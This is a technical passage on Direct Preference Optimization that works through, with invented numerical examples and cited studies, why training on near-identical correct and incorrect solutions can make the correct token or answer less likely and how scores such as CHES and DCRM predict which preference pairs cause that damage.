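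At a given margin $m$, DPO scales the gradient on each differing token by the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, whether the pair has one such token or a hundred. But this factor shrinks more slowly when fewer tokens differ, because the margin grows more slowly. When each differing token has contributed 0.22 nats, a pair with one such token has a margin of 0.22 and a weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ of 0.49, hardly below the initial 0.5. A pair with a hundred has a margin of 22 and a weight of 0.10.

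In *PairIT*, Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026) derive a related bound while comparing DPO with supervised training on pairs of similar molecules written as text strings. They assume that the margin grows at least in proportion to the edit distance, so the size of the DPO gradient is at most a constant times $e^{-\beta m}$, which shrinks exponentially as more tokens differ. They consider this a weakness of DPO because pairs with many edits soon stop contributing. Nearly identical solutions have the opposite problem, because their gradient can stay large for a long time. The bound does not prove that it will, since a single token can also build up a margin of 22 nats, by which point the gradient has faded just as much. The assumed link between margin and edit distance is plausible early in training, but they did not measure it.

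Equal sharing is also an idealisation. Copy B has four differing tokens, so an equal share would be 5.5 nats each, but three of them follow from the first. Once the model has written 14, "14 − 5 = 9" is correct arithmetic. DPO can therefore get part of the total change by making a correct subtraction less likely, rather than getting all of it from the wrong product.

### When the correct token loses probability anyway

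Raising the correct token's logit and lowering the wrong token's should always make the correct token more likely. Yuan and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 for answers that differ only in the last token, assuming that the hidden states are frozen and that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at the start. One DPO step then raises the log-probability of the correct token and lowers that of the wrong token by the same amount.

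The uniform start simplifies the formula but isn't essential. The gain already derived for a model that trains only its final layer, $C\lVert h\rVert^2(1 - q_w + q_l)$, cannot be negative for any starting probabilities. Razin and colleagues prove that the probability of the preferred token never decreases throughout training if there is a single prompt, answers are one token long, the hidden state is frozen and the steps are very small.

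Yet it collapses in the same paper's single-prompt experiments. Each prompt comes from the Persona dataset and contains a statement, and the model answers with one token to indicate whether it agrees. Before DPO, each model had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens. The table gives the largest falls, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
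|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of No and Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of No, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of Sure, Maybe, No, Never |

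Skipping the supervised stage, or replacing DPO with a related loss called IPO, gave similar results. In these examples, words with a different meaning gained probability only when the two answers in a pair meant much the same thing, such as No and Never. Large falls also happened with opposite answers, but there the probability went to harmless variants.

The frozen hidden state accounts for the disagreement. Write $u_v$ for the vector that gives token $v$ its logit, which Razin and colleagues call the token's unembedding. When the hidden state can change, a DPO step moves it in the direction $u_w - u_l$, since this widens the gap between the two logits fastest. But the model uses the same hidden state for every logit, so the logit of each token $v$ changes by a further $C\langle u_v, u_w - u_l\rangle$. The correct token's log-probability now changes by

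$$\Delta \log q_w \approx C\,\big[(1 - q_w + q_l)\lVert h\rVert^2 + \langle u_w - \bar u,\; u_w - u_l\rangle\big], \qquad \bar u = \sum_v q_v u_v$$

The part with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the gain from before. The inner product can be negative, and if it is negative enough, the correct token's probability falls.

This happens when the hidden state's movement raises another token's logit more than the correct token's. The movement changes the correct token's own logit by $C(\lVert u_w\rVert^2 - \langle u_w, u_l\rangle)$, which is small if the correct and wrong tokens have closely aligned unembeddings. The logit of a third token whose unembedding points along $u_w - u_l$ can then rise more. Razin and colleagues identify the same two factors in their formula, the alignment between the preferred and rejected unembeddings and the alignment of other tokens with their difference. Both are needed. If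 12 and 14 were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the inner product could not be negative.

To illustrate the effect with invented two-dimensional vectors, let $h = (0.63, 0.42)$. The three tokens below then have the same probabilities as before, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in log-probability, hidden state frozen | Change in log-probability, hidden state trained |
|---|---|---|---|
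| 12 | (9, 3) | +0.29C | −0.61C |
| 14 | (9, 0) | −0.86C | −10.8C |
| 13 | (0, 12) | −0.29C | +25.8C |

The unembeddings of 12 and 14 have the same large first component, so it cancels in their difference, $(0, 3)$. Moving the hidden state in that direction raises the logit of 12 somewhat and the logit of 13 four times as much. The margin grows in both columns. It grows much faster in the last column, but there the model ends up more likely to write 13.

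The cancellation may also explain why training a model to prefer No to Never can promote Yes. Unembeddings tend to encode meaning in their directions, so subtracting the unembeddings of two similar words removes much of what they share, and the remainder may have little to do with the preferred word. Razin and colleagues often found a relatively large component of $u_w - u_l$ perpendicular to $u_w$. They tested yes-or-no words rather than numbers, so we don't know whether 12 and 14 behave the same way. If they do, the consequences would be worse in mathematics, where Razin and colleagues note that almost any displacement is catastrophic because only a few answers to a problem are correct. After "3 × 4 =", for example, nearly every token other than 12 is wrong.

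Because the margin has to grow so far to reach 22 nats, a competing token can overtake 12 even if it gains slowly. Suppose 12 starts at probability 0.99 and 13 at 0.001, and 13 gains half a nat on 12 for every nat of margin. The initial gap is 6.9 nats, so 13 overtakes 12 when the margin is about 14. At that point the weight is still 40% of its initial value, and the loss has been improving throughout. Real rates would change during training, but 12 could collapse from 0.99 in this way even though the first few steps have almost no effect.

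Razin and colleagues' formula treats the hidden state as a free parameter, but in a real network the hidden state changes only when weights shared by many contexts change. The collapse does not depend on this simplification, because it also occurred in their experiments, which trained actual networks. For longer answers, the same analysis leads to a similarity measure called the CHES score.

They also use the frozen case to question another explanation, the squeezing effect proposed by Ren and Sutherland. Pushing down a rejected token on its own raises the logit of every other token in proportion to how likely that other token already is. The first table of pushes shows this as +0.7 on 12 and +0.1 on 13. In DPO, the chosen solution exactly offsets the push on 13, so squeezing alone cannot make the correct token less likely when the hidden state is frozen.

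Training on other pairs can also push the correct token down. In arithmetic, the same number is often correct in one problem and wrong in another. Suppose a second pair, about two boxes of seven pens, has 14 as the preferred answer and 12 as the rejected one. Training on it also pushes 12 down in the first problem if the hidden states of the two problems have a positive inner product, which Razin and colleagues almost always found between prompts in the same dataset. Their analysis shows that this can happen even when the pairs don't contradict each other. A pair with 15 preferred and 16 rejected also pushes 12 down in the first problem if the model gives 15 a higher probability than 16 there.

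### How unevenly DPO changes token probabilities

Direct measurements are scarce, particularly in mathematics. In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to logic, medical and mathematical questions, training the model to prefer a condensed solution over the longer correct ones it came from. They state that the update raises token probabilities precisely where the solutions differ, but they inferred this from how a solution's probability factorises into tokens and did not measure it. The inference is sound for the logits at the point where the solutions diverge. But a condensed rewrite probably departs from the original early on, and the loss then acts on matching tokens too. Razin and colleagues also show that the preferred token's probability need not rise.

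*Projected Distillation* provides the closest measurement for small edits, in which shared tokens contributed little. Fodeh and colleagues seem to find less concentration. They divided the tokens of structured records into content, such as labels, and formatting, such as brackets, commas and repeated field names. They found that DPO and several variants put a visible share of the gradient on formatting, and called this gradient dilution.

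This is compatible with a concentrated push at the divergence point. Some of the rejected records add or omit a whole entry, so formatting tokens differ between the two versions. In the others, the formatting after a wrong label follows a different context in each record, and a lot of identical punctuation may follow a single early error.

Changes can also be very uneven when the answers are long and differ throughout. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat instructions, and averaged the change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, while a small share changed drastically. A change of −10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the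 marker that ends an answer had the largest drop, and the outputs became longer.

A smaller $\beta$ produced more of these extreme changes, as expected if each pair then needs a larger margin. It also improved chat performance up to a point: the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with GPT-4, rose from 14.03 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 16.25 at $\beta = 0.01$, then fell to 12.36 at $\beta = 0.005$. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, did best at $\beta = 0.02$ and degenerated at $\beta = 0.005$. Liu and colleagues averaged over every position where a token appeared, so one cannot tell from their figures whether the largest changes happened where the chosen and rejected answers first diverged.

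## Why identical tokens after the difference can lose probability

After the two solutions diverge, they may still contain the same token at the same position, but the text before it differs. DPO therefore raises the token's probability after the correct text and lowers it after the error. If the network represents the two contexts similarly, the decrease can carry over to the correct solution and outweigh the increase, so the token becomes less likely there even though it is correct.

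Pal and colleagues used an argument of this kind to explain why small edit distance is harmful, and added the penalty in DPO-Positive for this reason. Yuan and colleagues restate the argument as a theorem. The danger is real, but the theorem assumes that the two contexts have the same logits, which is only partly true in a real network.

### The DPO-Positive argument

Take two solutions of equal length that differ in a single token at position $t$, like the chosen pens solution and copy A. At a later position $i$, both contain the same token $y_i$. Write $\pi_i^w$ for the model's probabilities for the next token at that position in the chosen solution, and $\pi_i^l$ for its probabilities in the rejected one. Pal and colleagues assume that $y_i$ is likelier after the correct token than after the error:

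$$\pi_i^w(y_i) > \pi_i^l(y_i)$$

If the incorrect solution is a corrupted copy of the correct one, the suffix originally followed the correct token, so the model should usually give it lower probability after the error.

As at the divergence point, the gradients with respect to the logits are $e_{y_i} - \pi_i^w$ and $e_{y_i} - \pi_i^l$, where $e_{y_i}$ is 1 at $y_i$ and 0 elsewhere. This time the token itself drops out when DPO subtracts the second from the first:

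$$(e_{y_i} - \pi_i^w) - (e_{y_i} - \pi_i^l) = \pi_i^l - \pi_i^w$$

The update moves the logits towards the distribution the model predicted after the error and away from the one it predicted after the correct token. The update's entry for $y_i$ is negative by assumption, so the logit of $y_i$ falls.

Theorem 3 of Yuan and colleagues gives the change in the chosen solution's log-probability at each position. With $q_w$ and $q_l$ for the probabilities of the correct and the wrong token at the divergence point, one DPO step produces

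$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \approx \begin{cases} 0 & i < t \\ C\,(1 - q_w + q_l) & i = t \\ C\,\langle e_{y_i} - \pi_i^w,\; \pi_i^l - \pi_i^w\rangle \le 0 & i > t \end{cases}$$

The paper's main text swaps $q_w$ and $q_l$ in the middle line. The order here follows the proof in the paper's appendix and matches the gain for a one-token answer. The chosen solution gains probability at one position and loses it at every later one, so it loses more when the identical suffix is longer.

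The last line requires slightly more than the stated assumption. Suppose that after the correct token the model gives $y_i$ and one competitor a probability of 0.5 each, and that after the error it gives $y_i$ 0.4, the competitor 0 and a third token 0.6. The update lowers the competitor's logit much more than it lowers the logit of $y_i$, so $y_i$ gains $0.2C$. $y_i$ is guaranteed to lose probability if every other token is at least as likely after the error as after the correct token.

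### Twelve small losses in copy A

In the pens problem, let the model give 12 a probability of 0.7 and 14 a probability of 0.2 at the divergence point. The correct token gains $(1 - 0.7 + 0.2)C = 0.5C$. Now suppose that each token of the suffix has a probability of 0.9 after 12 and 0.6 after 14, with two other tokens splitting the remainder equally. The change for one suffix token is

$$C\,\langle (0.1, -0.05, -0.05),\; (-0.3, 0.15, 0.15)\rangle = -0.045C$$

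Copy A has twelve such tokens, which together lose $0.54C$. The chosen solution as a whole loses $0.04C$. The margin still grows by $3.62C$, because the rejected solution loses $3.66C$.

This result depends heavily on how predictable the suffix is. If each suffix token has probability 0.99 after 12 and 0.95 after 14, with the remainder again split equally, each loses only $0.0006C$, and it would take more than 800 such tokens to cancel the gain at the divergence point. A competent model may well be this confident about the remaining tokens once a calculation is set up.

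However, the gain at the divergence point shrinks as the model becomes certain of 12. The table shows how many suffix tokens it would then take to cancel the gain if their probabilities stayed at their starting values.

| Margin from the first differing token (nats) | Gain remaining at that token | Suffix tokens needed, at 0.9 and 0.6 | Suffix tokens needed, at 0.99 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5C | 12 | 834 |
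| 5 | 0.015C | 1 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.001C | 1 | 2 |

Over a training run, the first differing token can add at most 0.36 nats to the chosen solution's log-probability, while the suffix can lose log-probability without such a limit. The chosen log-probability could therefore rise for a while and then fall, even for a single pair. If the suffix is predictable, the fall may come late or stay small.

### How much the two contexts share

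The subtraction that leaves $\pi_i^l - \pi_i^w$ applies both gradients to a single list of logits, but a language model computes two lists, one after "3 × 4 = 12." and another after "3 × 4 = 14.". In their appendix, Yuan and colleagues start with separate parameters for the two lists and then treat them as one list.

Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because one row of logits gives one set of probabilities, so $\pi_i^w$ and $\pi_i^l$ would be equal and the update would be zero. But the theorem holds if each context starts with its own logits and training always adds the same change to both.

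At the other extreme, each context has its own trainable logits. DPO then raises $y_i$ after the correct token, much as supervised training would, and lowers it after the error. In the 0.9 and 0.6 example, the chosen solution's token gains $(0.1^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2)C = 0.015C$ instead of losing $0.045C$. Training on identical suffix tokens would then always raise the correct solution's probability.

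Real networks are somewhere in between. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of a logit change in one context that carries over to the other. If only the final layer is trainable and the two hidden states have equal length, $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between those states. The inner product of the two logit gradients is 0.06 in this example, so the log-probability of each suffix token in the chosen solution changes by $C(0.015 - 0.06\kappa)$.

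| Carry-over $\kappa$ | Each suffix token, chosen solution | Each suffix token, rejected solution | Whole chosen solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.015C | −0.24C | +0.68C |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.225C | +0.5C |
| 0.5 | −0.015C | −0.21C | +0.32C |
| 1 | −0.045C | −0.18C | −0.04C |

The suffix tokens begin to lose probability in the correct solution once a quarter of the change in the incorrect solution carries over to it. The threshold is this low because the model is less sure of the token after the error, and less probable tokens have larger gradients. Dutulescu and colleagues note that for a token with probability $p$, the absolute values of the logit gradient add up to $2(1-p)$. This sum is 0.2 after the correct token and 0.8 after the error, so the downward push is four times as large as the upward one.

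If the wrong alternatives have the same relative probabilities in both contexts, the threshold for $\kappa$ is

$$\frac{1 - \pi_i^w(y_i)}{1 - \pi_i^l(y_i)}$$

or 0.25 here and 0.2 for the more predictable suffix. This is the cosine condition for a whole pair, applied to a single token.

At least initially, it takes a larger $\kappa$ to lower the probability of the whole chosen solution than that of a single suffix token. With twelve suffix tokens, each with probability 0.9 in the chosen solution and 0.6 in the rejected one, $\kappa$ would have to exceed 0.94 for the chosen solution to lose probability on the first step. With a hundred such tokens, a $\kappa$ of 0.33 would be enough.

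Carry-over and the gap in confidence are also related. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, $\kappa$ is close to 1, but the predictions are also nearly the same, so the tokens can lose little probability. If the predictions are very different, the hidden states probably differ too, which lowers $\kappa$. Tokens should lose the most probability when the network represents the contexts similarly overall but one feature, such as a wrong number, still changes its predictions.

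Razin and colleagues derive a more general result, Theorem 3, that covers this middle ground. In it, the change in the chosen answer's probability depends on inner products between hidden states at every pair of positions, both across the two answers and within the chosen one. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The 0.06 and 0.015 in the example are such coefficients.

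They found the coefficients were mostly positive across three models and two chat datasets. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, one of those datasets, more than 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different answers were positive. Some carry-over is therefore normal, but a positive inner product can be too small to do harm. Worked arithmetic may also differ from chat.

### Evidence from longer answers

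In mathematics, the chosen and rejected solutions often lose probability together. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train reasoning models to prefer shorter solutions and tracked the log-probabilities of both solutions in 1,000 pairs. Both fell in 75.4% of the pairs and both rose in 21.2%. The chosen solution rose and the rejected one fell, as intended, in only 3.4%.

Pan and colleagues partly blame a small edit distance, but the solutions in their pairs differed by more than one token. The models had sampled each solution separately, and the rejected one was always longer. A correct solution could serve as the rejected one only if it had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the chosen one. The edit distance in such a pair is at least half the chosen solution's length, because each extra token counts as an insertion.

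The extra length may explain part of the effect, since a longer rejected solution contributes more terms to its gradient. It probably does not explain all of it, because the two log-probabilities still moved in the same direction in 85.6% of cases with SimPO, which normalises for length, compared with 96.6% with DPO.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested more directly whether overlapping gradients do damage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 general preference pairs, with and without GAW-PO's reduced weights on aligned rejected tokens. Ordinary DPO did best at $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all of its benchmark performance at $\beta = 0.002$. The reweighted version kept improving as $\beta$ decreased, from an average of 41.99 across eleven benchmarks at $\beta = 0.1$ to 47.82 at $\beta = 0.002$.

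Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so it apparently matters which tokens DPO penalizes. Smaller weights on any rejected tokens also reduce the overall downward push, which could make training more stable. The experiment covers aligned tokens anywhere in the rejected answer, including those before its first error, so it does not isolate an identical suffix.

### When the error carries through

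The twelve equal losses also describe copy A poorly. After "3 × 4 = 14.", the second 12 is the surprising token because the text has just given the product as 14. After "12 − 5 =", 7 is the obvious continuation in both solutions.

Suppose instead that at this position the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and 14 a probability of 0.05 after the correct product, and that these probabilities are swapped after the error. Full carry-over then lowers the log-probability of the second 12 by about $0.13C$. If the other eleven suffix tokens each have a probability of 0.99 after the correct product and 0.95 after the error, their log-probabilities fall by less than $0.01C$ in total. The chosen solution's log-probability rises by $0.37C$ on the first step and starts to fall only after the first differing token has contributed about 2 nats of margin.

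At this position, 12 would lose probability mainly to 14, because the update lowers the logit of 12 by $0.85C$ and raises that of 14 by the same amount. DPO would teach the model to calculate 3 × 4 = 12 and then subtract 5 from 14. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement catastrophic.

Copy B has 14 at this position in the rejected solution, so the two tokens no longer cancel. With the same probabilities and full carry-over, the update to the logits of 12, 14 and everything else is

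$$C\,\big[(0.1, -0.05, -0.05) - (-0.05, 0.1, -0.05)\big] = C\,(0.15, -0.15, 0)$$

The second 12 now gains about $0.02C$. The two 7s gain similar amounts if the model is equally confident about them. The remaining nine suffix tokens, such as the minus sign and "The answer is", have nearly the same probability after 14 as after 12, so their updates almost cancel.

With these numbers, the chosen solution gains about $0.57C$ when DPO compares it with copy B. Copy B has an edit distance of 4, compared with 1 for copy A, but it is the safer rejected solution because its suffix follows from its error, while copy A's suffix contradicts its error. The number of edits matters only indirectly, because an error that carries through usually changes more tokens.

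An update at one position can also affect another, which complicates the comparison. At the divergence point, DPO raises the probability of 12 and lowers that of 14, and some of this change carries over to the second 12. If the hidden states at the two positions were fully aligned, this would add $0.15C$, enough to offset the loss of $0.13C$ in copy A. Such effects could be common because worked solutions often repeat numbers.

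DPO makes copy B's correct subtraction, "14 − 5 = 9", less likely, and that could also damage "12 − 5 = 7" if the network uses the same weights for both. This position-by-position calculation leaves out that effect. In the examples in Dutulescu and colleagues, their method gives larger weights to tokens near the point of divergence and low weights to tokens that merely follow from the error, which also suggests that penalizing the latter would work against the chosen answers.

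### A test with sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared text by training GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, to label the sentiment of a passage. They wrote the correct and incorrect labels in four styles.

| Style | Shared text around the label | What the theory predicts for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | none | rises |
| Short suffix | a few tokens after it | gains less, or falls |
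| Long suffix | more tokens after it | gains less still, or falls further |
| Prefix and suffix | tokens on both sides | suffix still pulls it down, prefix has no direct effect |

The chosen log-probability fell in the short-suffix and long-suffix versions, in line with the theorem. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these are the runs in which the measured gradients met the condition for that log-probability to rise.

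This admission considerably weakens the support for the mechanism. Theorem 3 is itself a first-order result, and it predicts a fall only because the inner product of the two gradients becomes too large. Adding a suffix may well have caused the fall, but possibly in another way, such as through interference between passages with opposite labels.

The task also differs from copy A in that its fixed suffix can follow either label equally naturally. Supervised training on such answers would make the suffix highly predictable after both labels, so there is little reason to expect it to be much more likely after the correct one, as Pal and colleagues' assumption requires. An arithmetic suffix that contradicted the wrong token would be a better test.

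### Gradient dilution

DPO's gradient is strongest where the two solutions diverge, but Fodeh and colleagues found that a noticeable share of it goes to formatting, an effect called gradient dilution. The tokens that determine whether an answer is right made up only about 20.0% of the text in their structured records of patient messages and 13.4% in those of scientific findings.

The two descriptions are compatible because one is about the push on each token and the other is about the total. At the first differing token, the net push on the logits is +1 for the correct token and −1 for the wrong one, so the absolute values always add up to 2. A matching suffix token contributes $2(1-p)$ in each of its two contexts. The totals for copy A are below, without the common factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

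| Probability of each suffix token after 12 and after 14 | Push per suffix token | Push on all twelve | Suffix share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 | 86% |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.26 | 12% |

In the first row, each suffix token has half the push of the divergence point, but the suffix tokens together have six times as much. In the last row, the divergence point has more push than all the suffix tokens combined. Shared tokens after an edit contributed little in *Projected Distillation*, which suggests that its suffixes were highly predictable, though that study measured likelihoods rather than gradients.

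At a given margin, the logits of 12 and 14 receive the same gradient at the divergence point whether the suffix has two tokens or two hundred, because DPO does not divide a fixed amount of gradient among the tokens. The word "dilution" is therefore accurate only if the training code limits the overall size of each update, as gradient clipping does.

A long suffix does have an indirect effect, because it adds to the margin. If each context has its own logits, each suffix token in the first row adds $0.255C$ to the margin, nearly all of it because the token becomes less likely in the rejected solution. The twelve tokens add about $3.1C$, compared with $2C$ from the first differing token. About 60% of the margin's early growth therefore comes from making correct text less likely after an error. This growth makes the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrink sooner, when the model has more left to learn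 about the multiplication.

Dilution is also different from a loss of probability. When a correct token becomes less likely while the margin improves, Fodeh and colleagues call it preferred-token erosion. This can happen whenever the other tokens raise the margin by more than the eroded token lowers it. In Copy A with full carry-over, for example, each suffix token loses $0.045C$ while the margin grows by $3.62C$. Large gradients on the suffix don't imply erosion, because with separate logits the same gradients would make the correct solution more likely.

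Fodeh and colleagues also tried giving critical tokens more weight in their own loss, which should reduce dilution. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score on the most detailed labels in patient messages rose from 78.08 to 79.58. The other six scores across the two datasets improved by less than a point each. Their loss already included a term that protects low-probability tokens in the correct record, so the same weights might help ordinary DPO more.

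## Whether small edit distance predicts the damage

Razin and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They found that small edit distance did not predict which pairs would make the chosen answer less likely after training on them, but the CHES score, which is based on the model's hidden states, did. However, the test used chat answers, and even the closest pairs probably differed in many more tokens than the pens solutions do, so the test is weak evidence about solutions that differ by a single number.

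Edit distance is also limited as a predictor because it is symmetric. Swapping the chosen and rejected solutions leaves it unchanged but can reverse the effect of training. In the earlier two-parameter example, with gradients (2, 0) and (3, 1), the chosen solution's log-probability fell by $2C$. With the roles swapped, the chosen solution has the longer gradient, and its log-probability rises by $4C$.

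### The percentile test

Razin and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 from AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences between chat answers, and filtered out a few unsuitable ones. They ranked the pairs by similarity and selected five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They ran DPO separately on each subset and measured the change in the mean log-probability of its chosen answers, averaged over three runs. The models were Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and, on AlpacaFarm only, OLMo-1B.

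Ranking pairs by CHES score put the subsets in exact order of damage. Training on high-scoring pairs severely lowered the chosen answers' log-probability, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. Normalised edit distance was a poor predictor. When pairs were ranked by it, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every subset, and the few falls were minor. The inner product of the two answers' final hidden states did no better, so using the model's internals is not enough to predict the damage well.

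The test of small edit distance used the 512 closest chat pairs, about a tenth of the UltraFeedback sample. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built several datasets from UltraFeedback prompts and found average edit distances of 370 to 542 tokens. The closest tenth would be well below average, but independently written answers rarely differ by only one to four tokens, so the test mostly compared fairly different answers with very different ones.

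Razin and colleagues accept that Pal and colleagues showed, in controlled settings, that small edit distance can cause displacement, but they object to using it as a general indicator. The two results are compatible if the harm depends on features, such as a long identical suffix that contradicts the error, that deliberately corrupted solutions have but ordinary pairs of similar chat answers lack.

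### What the CHES score measures

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen solution's tokens, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected solution. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

CHES has the same form as the gradient condition for a single DPO step, in which the chosen solution loses probability if $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is positive. CHES replaces the gradients with summed hidden states, which take much less computation because they need only one pass through the model. Unlike edit distance, CHES changes when the chosen and rejected solutions swap places.

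The CHES score simplifies Razin and colleagues' Theorem 3 by setting all the coefficients of the inner products between hidden states to 1. They chose this because, on average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in their data. The simplification worked well for chat but may work less well for arithmetic, because worked calculations contain many tokens that the model is almost certain of. The coefficients involving such a token are close to zero, so it hardly affects the theorem's prediction, but CHES gives it full weight.

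CHES also depends heavily on answer length, because almost all inner products between hidden states are positive. Suppose, for example, that every hidden state has norm 1, any two different hidden states have an inner product of 0.5, and the answers share no prefix.

| Tokens in chosen answer | Tokens in rejected answer | CHES |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | +1,200 |
| 100 | 100 | −50 |
| 125 | 100 | −1,625 |

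The top and bottom rows could be the same two answers with their roles swapped, and the edit distance would be the same. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern in their data, where the rejected answer was often longer in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring ones. They did not report how well the length difference alone predicted the damage, so some of the score's success may be due to length.

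A mathematical example is consistent with this. The longer rejected solutions in *ChainPrune* gave the pairs a large edit distance but would also tend to give them a high CHES score. Pan and colleagues report that reasoning performance declined after DPO on these pairs.

### Similar refusals

Another experiment suggests that CHES captures more than length. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, using a reward model to break ties. The model already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

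They then ranked the pairs with a version of CHES that divides each sum of hidden states by the number of tokens in the answer. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% raised the refusal rate. Less training could explain why the rate stopped falling, but not why it rose. However, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal have a much clearer label, so the filter may have helped partly by selecting more informative comparisons.

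The harmful pairs in this experiment had similar meanings, and often both responses refused the request or both complied. Nearly identical mathematical solutions have similar wording, but one is correct and the other is not. The refusal result is therefore not a reason to discard such pairs.

### A shared prefix in the CHES score

When two solutions share a prefix, the hidden states are identical up to and including the one that predicts the first differing token. Let $P$ be the sum of these common states, and let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the remaining states in the chosen and rejected solutions. For the pens solution and copy A, $P$ covers five states and each $S$ covers twelve. Substituting $H_w = P + S_w$ and $H_l = P + S_l$ gives

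$$\text{CHES} = \langle P + S_w,\; S_l - S_w\rangle$$

The prefix cancels out of the difference on the right but remains on the left, where it can amplify differences between the later states. This matches the cross-terms in the gradient calculation. The table gives an example with invented two-dimensional vectors, $P = (40, 0)$ and $S_w = (10, 2)$.

| $S_l$ | CHES without the prefix | CHES with the prefix |
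|---|---|---|
| (11, −2) | +2 | +42 |
| (9, −2) | −18 | −58 |
| (10, 2), identical to $S_w$ | 0 | 0 |

A long prefix can therefore make the score much higher or much lower, depending on the direction in which the later states differ, so it is not harmful in itself. If the two solutions have the same length, the length-normalised score behaves the same way, because it is the original score divided by the square of that length.

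Identical solutions have a CHES score of zero for any prefix, and DPO makes no update on them because their gradients cancel. But DPO can still make an update on other pairs that score zero. If both solutions end at their first differing token, $S_w$ and $S_l$ are both empty and the score is zero, but DPO still pushes the two final tokens apart. CHES includes the effect of the error on later hidden states but leaves out the update at the error itself, which has a separate term in Razin and colleagues' full theorem. CHES therefore could not have predicted the collapse of single-token answers, since all such pairs score zero.

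A score of zero can also be high relative to other pairs. In the length example, a pair of unrelated 100-token answers scored −50. In a dataset where most scores are negative, a pair of identical solutions, which scores zero, would rank among the most dangerous, even though training on it does nothing.

### Why the harm cannot simply grow with similarity

If greater similarity always meant greater harm, identical solutions would be the worst of all. The gradients show what happens as two solutions become more alike. Write the rejected gradient as $g_l = g_w + \delta d$, where $d$ is a fixed direction and $\delta$ is the size of the difference. One step then gives

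$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx -C\,\delta\,\langle g_w, d\rangle, \qquad \Delta m \approx C\,\delta^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

If $\langle g_w, d\rangle$ is positive, the chosen solution loses probability. Halving $\delta$ halves that loss but cuts the growth of the margin to a quarter, so the chosen solution loses twice as much probability per unit of margin.

More similar pairs can thus do less damage per step but more by the time they reach a given margin. DPO slows down only as the margin grows, so a close pair can keep causing small losses for longer. If $\langle g_w, d\rangle$ is negative, the same argument applies to gains.

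This may partly explain why the percentile test found little harm from close pairs. Because the subsets were the same size, the test is closer to a comparison at equal amounts of training than at equal margins. However, the calculation is only first-order, and real gradients change direction during training. Real edits also can't become arbitrarily small. Solutions that differ in one token still produce a full-strength push at that token, while identical solutions produce none, so the effect jumps between an edit distance of 0 and 1.

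### Choosing close pairs on purpose

Some methods deliberately select similar pairs, on the theory that irrelevant differences are noise. A model that compares a correct, formal answer with an incorrect, casual one could learn to be formal. Huang and Goyal propose a score called the distance calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

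Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the chosen and rejected answers, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if its reward difference is large relative to its edit distance and log-probability difference.

They trained models on chat datasets with different average scores and measured how much each model's win rate on AlpacaEval improved. The improvement had a correlation of 0.59 with DCRM, 0.43 with the reward difference, −0.55 with the probability difference and −0.51 with edit distance. Smaller edit distances went with better results, contrary to what one might expect from Pal and colleagues' warning.

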